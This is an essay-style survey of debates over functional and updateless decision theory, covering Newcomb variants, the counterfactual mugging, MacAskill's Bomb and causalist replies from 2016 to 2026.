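In Nesov's puzzle, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, Omega has explained all this and asked for the money, and you will not play again.

CDT and EDT both say to keep the $100. So does TDT, because an agent who has seen tails no longer gives any weight to the possibility of heads. Yudkowsky believed in July 2009 that an AI able to rewrite itself would decide in advance to pay, but he had no general theory that gave this answer. Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

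Pay on tails = ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails = $0

These figures are for an Omega that never errs. If Omega is equally accurate about payers and refusers, paying is the better policy whenever its accuracy exceeds 50.5%.

Under Dai's theory, the agent pays in the mugging because it never discards the heads branch. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he described an agent as a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program in one or more places. To choose, the agent works out how the world-program would run if its code returned each possible output for that input. In the mugging, the same code determines what the agent does on tails and what Omega predicts on heads, so returning "pay" loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads.

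Dai showed that UDT often gives the same results as ordinary updating, although it sounds like a refusal to learn from evidence. He considered an agent that predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white. The best rule, judged before any draw, is to give red a probability equal to the share of red balls remaining. An agent that follows this rule responds to each draw exactly as a Bayesian would. UDT differs from updating only when the agent's action after one observation affects its results in cases where it observes something else.

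In the August 2009 version, the agent chose the best output for the input it had received. Dai revised the theory in February 2010 so that the agent chooses a policy, which says what to do for each possible input. The change matters when the best response to one observation depends on the response to another. Dai left large problems open. He assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" for estimating what its code's output would imply, without explaining how that intuition would work, and he did not know how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

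UDT makes explicit a principle that the 2008 post only suggested. Paying is the better policy before the toss, much as committing to one box is better before Omega's prediction. Causalists agree about the value of the policy but deny that someone who has already seen tails should still follow it.

### Functional decision theory and the transparent boxes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, introduced FDT in *New paper: "Cheating Death in Damascus"* (March 2017). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave a fuller account that October. FDT is a general statement of the approach behind TDT and UDT. According to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an agent who follows FDT picks the output of her algorithm that works out best once she accounts for every place where the algorithm runs.

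Yudkowsky and Soares set the theories side by side. Let V be the value of the outcome, a an act and x what the agent has observed. In notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" means setting a variable to some value and changing only what lies downstream of it. The agent picks the act that maximises one of these expectations:

EDT: E[V | act = a, observation = x]

CDT: E[V | do(act = a), observation = x]

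FDT: E[V | do(FDT(x) = a)]

To compare her options, an agent using CDT imagines changing her physical act, whereas an agent using FDT imagines changing her decision function's output for the input x, along with everything that depends on that output. In EDT and CDT, her observation of x is evidence that rules out every situation in which she would have seen something else, while in FDT it only identifies which output she is choosing.

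The second difference has no effect in the standard Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, but it matters when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw that box full. If she does see the million, then under either CDT or EDT she should take both boxes, because she already knows what they contain and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

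FDT tells her to leave the $1,000. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that she would take both boxes if the second were empty. The two possible outputs for "I see a full box" then have these values:

Leave the $1,000 = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take both = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She makes this calculation while looking at the money. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which she would probably have seen an empty box.

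Yudkowsky and Soares defended this surprising advice by comparing it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 there. He is very good at detecting lies but has no way to make her pay. Many people think she should pay, even though she is already safe by then. The rescue corresponds to the full box, and the payment to the $1,000 left behind. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that intuitions about such cases depend too much on how the story is told. They also noted that the desert case has moral overtones, because a passenger who refused to pay would be betraying someone who had saved her life. That weakens the comparison, since someone who cares about keeping her word could pay the driver under CDT too.

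*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field. The title refers to a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had an appointment with him all along. If Death predicts perfectly, the man will die wherever he goes, so FDT advises him to stay and save the cost of the journey. CDT gives him no stable advice, because the more he expects to stay in Damascus, the better Aleppo looks, and vice versa. Yudkowsky and Soares had earlier written that a follower of CDT would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin, even though letting it decide would give him a 50% chance of escaping.

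### Supposing that a function had a different output

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), questioning whether FDT gives definite advice and whether its followers really do better. The second question later became the main subject of dispute.

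If FDT outputs "one box" in Newcomb's problem, that output is a mathematical fact, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent must suppose that FDT has a different output, which is mathematically impossible. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles. Schwarz objected that "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions".

In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false claim, so if FDT had recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain $1,000,000. Schwarz's second worry was that the agent's probabilities would no longer be coherent, because she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that it rules out. He also asked whether FDT would still give the same answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to this one.

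Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated part of this. They pointed out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false without knowing whether it is. Their formal theory assumes a diagram of what depends on the function's output, just as CDT assumes a causal diagram. Pearl had worked out how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for the diagrams FDT needs. They called this gap "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT.

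The comparison with unproved conjectures works best for an agent who doesn't yet know what she will decide. Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that such an agent considers outputs that are impossible but that she doesn't know to be impossible. His argument is less helpful for an agent who can prove in advance which option she will take.

Schwarz suggested the simpler supposition that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This could have been true without any change to mathematics. Kocurek develops the idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, although he favours CDT. Most people don't know exactly which algorithm they follow, so they can ask what would happen if their algorithm, whichever it is, recommended one box, and still get FDT's answer in Newcomb's problem. An artificial agent that knows its own source code may be unable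 to avoid impossible suppositions this way. Kocurek thinks existing theories of such suppositions can be adapted for these agents, and he shows how to keep the probabilities coherent, but he considers it an open question which theory to use.

There is little sign that work from 2025 or 2026 has settled the problem. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post from August 2025 or later, notes that FDT still has no axiomatic formal system. It proposes using Schwarz's objection as a filter. If supposing the wrong output makes everything provable, the agent could discard any option whose supposition leads to a contradiction and keep the one that remains. Its author doubts that this will work. Another difficulty is that the filter finds the option FDT already recommends, whereas the agent was supposed to reach a recommendation by comparing the options. One personal blog is weak evidence about the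 state of a field, but it agrees with Kocurek that the problem remains open.

### When two processes run the same algorithm

The philosopher William MacAskill raised a different objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He doubted that there is a fact about whether the predictor is running the agent's algorithm, or something that represents it, and FDT requires there to be one.

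MacAskill imagined an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that displays a minus sign only when the first does not. If the sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator computes the answer and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The foreign calculator's internal workings are the same in both cases, so which algorithm it runs depends on how people interpret the sign. He argued that, by the same reasoning, whether a predictor has run your algorithm depends on how someone chooses to interpret its workings, and that functional decision theory's advice therefore depends on this choice too.

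He also argued that most predictors would not need to run anything like the agent's algorithm. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. It will do better than chance, which is enough to create a Newcomb problem if the prize is large. The prediction does not depend on the agent's decision function, so FDT would treat the correlation like the one between smoking and cancer and recommend taking both boxes.

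Abram Demski, who also works on these theories, suggested that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing in the nationality game. MacAskill replied that they would then lose much of their motivation for FDT, because the intuition in favour of one box never depended on how the predictor worked. Demski's suggestion fits the 2008 argument better than MacAskill allows. Yudkowsky had said that Omega responds to the choice itself. A predictor who checks passports does not, so a Scot who took both boxes would probably leave with $1,001,000. But one-boxers would still be richer on average in this game, so a defender of FDT who two-boxes there can no longer treat that difference in wealth as sufficient proof that one-boxing is rational.

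In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski said that FDT was vague partly by design, as an umbrella term for a family of theories. He said that UDT states the central idea more precisely, which is that an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility according to the starting probabilities. In a one-player game whose moves and chance events are fully specified, such as the counterfactual mugging, one can list the policies and calculate the value of each without supposing anything impossible. Demski acknowledged that this does not cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics, but he thought that rival theories faced similar problems there.

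His reply works for the transparent boxes and the mugging as philosophers usually state them, because they specify how the prediction depends on the agent's policy. It doesn't fully answer MacAskill, who asked how an agent could know that a real predictor fits such a description. Anyone who writes the game so that the prediction depends on the player's policy has already assumed that the predictor is tracking the player's decision and not her nationality.

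## Philosophers' defences of causal decision theory, 2016 to 2026

Everyone in this dispute accepts that one-boxers leave richer, but defenders of CDT deny that this shows they chose well. Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill criticised FDT directly, as did a blogger in 2026. Adam Bales, Ian Wells, J. Dmitri Gallow and Brian Weatherson answered evidentialists, above all Arif Ahmed, who argue from one-boxers' greater wealth to EDT. Objections to the evidentialists may not apply to Yudkowsky's argument, because they count everything that a choice is evidence for, while he counts only what depends on the decision itself.

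### When a comparison is fair

In 2018 Bales described a game in which wealth is clearly a misleading guide to who chose rationally. Each player presses a button marked "black" or one marked "blonde". Black-haired players who press "black" get $1,000,000, blonde players who press "blonde" get $100, and anyone who presses the wrong button gets nothing. If the two groups are the same size and 99% of each press their own button, people who press "black" average $990,000 and people who press "blonde" average $99, but a blonde player would still get nothing by pressing "black".

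Bales concluded that comparing players' winnings is a fair way to judge their choices only if their circumstances are the same except for the choice and whatever the choice makes a difference to. The button game does not meet this condition. Whether Newcomb's problem meets it depends on what "makes a difference" means. If it means "causes", the comparison is unfair, because one-boxers and two-boxers faced different boxes and their choices did not cause the difference. If it means "is evidence for", the comparison is fair, but an evidentialist who relies on this second meaning has already assumed that CDT is wrong. Bales called the result a deadlock rather than a victory for CDT, because a causalist who insists on the first meaning also assumes what she wants to prove.

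Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break the deadlock in 2016 with a game about three crates, A, B and C, and a perfect predictor. Crate B always pays at least as much as A, so a causalist rules out A. She then knows that the predictor did not expect A, and in the remaining cases C pays at least as much as B, so she takes C. But the predictor leaves all three crates empty for people who take C, while people who take A get $1,000,000. With empty crates every choice pays the same, so the causalist can't reply, as she does in Newcomb's problem, that her choice earned her more than the alternative would have. Bales answered that the argument still has to show that C was a worse choice than A, and that it was not worse for someone facing three empty crates.

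Schwarz extended the point to FDT in a 2021 blog post. He argued that winnings are relevant only if everyone faced the same choice, and that the theories disagree about when two people do. Schwarz would hold fixed everything outside a person's control, including the contents of the box, and by that measure two-boxers do better. Ahmed would hold fixed what the person knows, which favours one-boxers in the standard problem. Defenders of FDT treat someone who sees a full transparent box and someone who sees an empty one as facing the same choice, which favours people who would leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz admitted that he could not justify his own measure without assuming his conclusion, but argued that nobody else could justify theirs either, because such arguments "always beg the question". Yudkowsky's 2008 proposal to start from the agents who end up rich and work back to what is reasonable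 still requires some prior view about which agents to compare.

### Blue eyes and brain scans

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells argued that one-boxers end up richer because they have better opportunities. In his game Bluecomb, an observer looks at each player the day before and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and leaves with $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Blue is far richer, but forgoes $1,000 each time by leaving the other box. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes here, because a player who knows her eye colour learns nothing about the opaque box's contents from her choice.

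Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan and fills the box for anyone with a neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. Wells argued that this predictor rewards the property just as the observer rewards blue eyes.

Yudkowsky could accept the verdict on Bluecomb. He had said in 2008 that people may envy a gene that Omega rewards, and FDT also recommends taking both boxes there, since nobody's eye colour depends on her decision. The brain scan is harder to classify. If the property it detects is only an inclination that careful thought can overcome, it is like eye colour, and someone who has it can still take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. But if the property is the process that settles her decision, someone who has it will almost never take both boxes, and a predictor who detects it is detecting the decision. Wells's description fits either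 possibility. Causalists will say the difference doesn't matter because nobody can change yesterday's scan, but that is the premise in dispute. Bluecomb shows that average wealth alone proves nothing, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim about wealth that depends on how a person decides.

Ahmed's *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* questions the causalist defence that poor two-boxers never had an opportunity to get more. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to stop a person from choosing differently but never has to step in. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the usual view of what opportunities that person lacks cannot use the causalist defence. His argument does not apply to causalists who reject that view.

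### A game with equal opportunities

Wells also looked for a game in which evidentialists would do worse and could not blame their opportunities. He called it Newcomb Coin Toss. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player can take the box free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it free brings an average gain of $1,000, and paying brings an average loss of $2,000. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay, and sets a light by these rules:

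| | The predictor expects her to take it free | The predictor expects her to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | A second coin toss decides |
| Invoice in the box | A second coin toss decides | Light off |

The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that she follows EDT. If she looked, she would calculate:

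Light on, pay = $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000

Light on, take it free = ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000 ≈ $2,667

Light off, pay = ⅓ × $3,000 − ⅔ × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667

Light off, take it free = −$4,000

She can foresee that she would pay for the box whatever she saw, with an average loss of $2,000. To avoid this, she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, which reduces her average loss to $1,000. The coin gives both players the same chance of a cheque, but a causalist pays nothing at either stage and gains $1,000 on average.

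An evidentialist could avoid the loss if she could bind herself to look and then take the box free. Wells replied that the causalist can't bind herself either, and still does better. The game does not count against FDT, though. No policy affects the coin, so under FDT the player should also skip the fee and take the box free.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denied that Wells had described a decision problem in which his claim is true. He derived four possible problems from the example and argued that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also gave a case in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but end up poorer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, took the complaint to be that the two players have different evidence from the start, because each knows which theory she will follow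 later. He replied that this is also true of Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer expects an empty box and a one-boxer expects a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, evidentialists lose their original argument too.

Weatherson then designed a game that avoids Ahmed's complaint. The player sees how a coin landed and says "Up" or "Down" to a demon, who has predicted her strategy and tries to guess how the coin landed. After heads, everyone should say "Up". After tails, a follower of EDT says "Down", which tells the demon how the coin landed, and she averages 42 units of utility. A follower of Gallow's version of CDT always says "Up", which tells the demon nothing about the coin, and she averages 127. But most of her advantage comes from a prize of 400 for fooling the demon after heads. If that prize were worth less than 60, the follower of EDT would average more, although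 neither player would choose differently. Weatherson concluded that evidentialists cannot coherently use the argument from riches. He did not extend this conclusion to Levinstein and Soares, because defenders of FDT already judge a choice by which theory it would have been best to adopt.

### Money earned and money found

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, an imagined dialogue, offers causalists a different link between money and good choices. The two-boxer argues that a choice should be judged by how much more wealth it creates than the alternative would have, and points out that an heir's fortune doesn't show that he invests well. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the two boxes hold an average of $901,000 for one-boxers, who take $900,000 of it, and $101,000 for two-boxers, who take it all.

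Gallow's two-boxer accepts an awkward consequence. Suppose one envelope holds $20, and another holds $100 if a predictor, again right 90% of the time, expected the player to take the $20, and is otherwise empty. A player who takes the uncertain envelope gets $10 on average, which is $10 less than she would have got from the other. A player who takes the $20 gets $70 less than she would have got from the other envelope, which in her case holds $90 on average. Measured by how much each gave up, the first player chose better, although on average she ends up with half as much money.

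Other two-boxers reject the standard CDT formula in cases of this kind. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells imagine a player who may take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes that hold $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, it put the $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Whatever she believes, at least one box has an expected content of $50 or more, so the envelope is never the best choice under the formula. But if she takes a box, she will probably find it empty. Spencer and Wells say that she should take the envelope, but they still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the player knows that the two boxes together contain more than the opaque box alone.

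### Which agents come out ahead

In his referee report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz disputed the claim that followers of FDT do better. If two people face the same pair of transparent boxes, the one who follows CDT leaves with $1,000 more, whether the second box is full or empty. Across a population, followers of FDT often do better because they more often find the second box full. The same pattern appears in blackmail. Suppose that paying $1 would save a person from ruin, and that blackmailers threaten only people they expect to pay. Followers of FDT refuse to pay, so they receive few threats, but any who are threatened are ruined when they could have avoided it for $1.

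In a 2019 comment, Schwarz accepted that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he thought this was the wrong test. He preferred to compare the theories' results across many decision problems, however people came to face them, though he said he could not prove this test was better. He also pointed out that a causalist who is too proud to pay can deter blackmailers, because refusing is what she wants most.

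Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) defends a test closer to Yudkowsky's and explains the disagreement as one about experimental design. An experimenter measuring the effect of an act would hold the contents of the boxes fixed and vary what people take, and two-boxing would add $1,000. An experimenter measuring the effect of a decision theory would vary which theory people follow and let the predictor examine them, and people whose theories recommend one-boxing would get the million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so one-boxers need not accept EDT. Greene thinks that evidentialists' winnings do not vindicate EDT, because evidentialists end up poor when the boxes are transparent. His account makes "winning" more precise than the 2008 post did, but leaves open whether someone facing the boxes should go by the experiment on theories or the one on acts.

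Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to fair problems, whose outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz objected that "depends" is ambiguous. If it includes evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it covers only what would happen if the agent acted differently, a causalist will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on a box whose contents she can't affect. Schwarz saw a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but called it "tailored to FDT".

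He also described a case in which followers of FDT live worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT tells him to have children, because if it advised against it, he would probably never have been born. If he follows CDT instead, he stays childless and is happier. But he owes his existence to a father who followed FDT, so the comparison favours CDT only if the father's theory is held fixed.

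### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill's main counterexample in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you, and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she tells you in a note that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

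Under both CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100, but under FDT you should take Left and burn, because if your decision function had that output, the predictor would almost certainly have left that box empty. MacAskill argued that this violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who is certain of her situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the most utility.

Abram Demski replied that the policies should be compared as UDT compares them, by their expected utility before anyone has read the note. Let D be the sum of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death is to suffer. The two policies then have these expected losses:

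Loss from a policy of taking Left = D ÷ 10²⁴

Loss from a policy of taking Right = $100

Taking Left is the better policy if D is less than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶. Anyone who would accept a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of that death to save $100 should agree. The calculation assumes that the predictor simulated someone who saw the bomb. As one commenter pointed out, if the simulated person saw an empty box, you should take Right even under UDT once you see a bomb.

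A MIRI employee compared MacAskill's objection to mocking passengers for boarding a plane that later crashed. But the passengers did not know the plane would crash, whereas you can see the bomb. Several commenters gave a better reply, that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids Parfit's rescued passenger from paying her driver, since by then she is certain that paying will only cost her money. Someone who thinks she should pay, and not just because she promised, cannot accept the principle without exceptions.

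MacAskill also doubted Demski's standard. Suppose you first believe you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then taste both and find the opposite. He said that under a standard based on your starting probabilities, you should choose avocado. Demski answered that the best policy from the start is to eat whichever you turn out to like. His reply answers the sandwich example and gives "winning" a definite meaning, but it doesn't show why someone who can see the bomb should care how her policy would have done in the other cases.

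### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill found several measures of success in the FDT paper, including lifetime utility, average returns from a repeated problem and results in fair problems. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were most often asking which decision procedure would serve a person best over her life. CDT and EDT instead address what makes an act right. The best procedure also depends on the world a person lives in. If people there burned followers of FDT at the stake, almost any other procedure would serve her better.

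MacAskill proposed a global version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their expected effects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a person should become someone who cooperates, because others may recognise cooperators and treat them better. He saw no contradiction in this, since the act and the character are different things.

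Demski replied that if followers of CDT could choose a procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT, while followers of FDT would keep their own theory. He saw FDT's stability as an advantage. MacAskill could grant the point, since he allowed that a good disposition can lead to irrational acts. The two disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should be one that its followers would choose to keep.

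### The exchange of summer 2026

On 29 June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, renewed the attack on the claim that FDT gets the most utility. In one example, a predictor gives a million dollars to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem and nothing to people who would one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude this game as unfair, because the reward depends on behaviour in a different dilemma. An agent who chose her policy from her starting probabilities could also take the game into account, and would plan to two-box if she thought this game more likely than Newcomb's problem.

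The blogger also argued that evidentialists do better in the smoking lesion because they smoke less and so are healthier on average. Non-smokers are healthier than smokers in that story, but following EDT does not make anyone less likely to have the lesion. Evidentialists as a group would therefore be no healthier than followers of FDT, unless the lesion also affects which theory people adopt.

Bentham's Bulldog also objected, like MacAskill, that a beneficial disposition need not be a rational one, and that decision theory concerns only what it is rational to do. A commenter on LessWrong answered that you can "define your way to victory" like this. Bentham's Bulldog wrote that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT, not even Levinstein, who co-wrote its 2020 defence. The commenter replied that many of the most accomplished philosophers now do some of their work in industry and that a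 significant share of them accept some form of FDT, but gave no figures.

On 8 July another LessWrong contributor proposed a compromise called "commitment theory". A person who adopts it resolves now that, in every situation, she will do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. She then refuses blackmail, pays Parfit's driver and even takes the box with the bomb, as FDT recommends, but she need not call these acts rational. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study how to bind one's future self to irrational ones. The contributor preferred the usual interpretation of FDT but thought that critics of FDT would find this one less absurd.

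The proposal drops Yudkowsky's claim that the winning choice is the rational one. It also goes further than CDT can justify, because a causalist has no reason to make a resolution for the sake of a prediction already made or a counterfactual mugging in which the coin has already landed tails. The agent must also keep the resolution when the time comes, and the contributor acknowledged that it is an empirical question whether anyone could do so in front of a real bomb.
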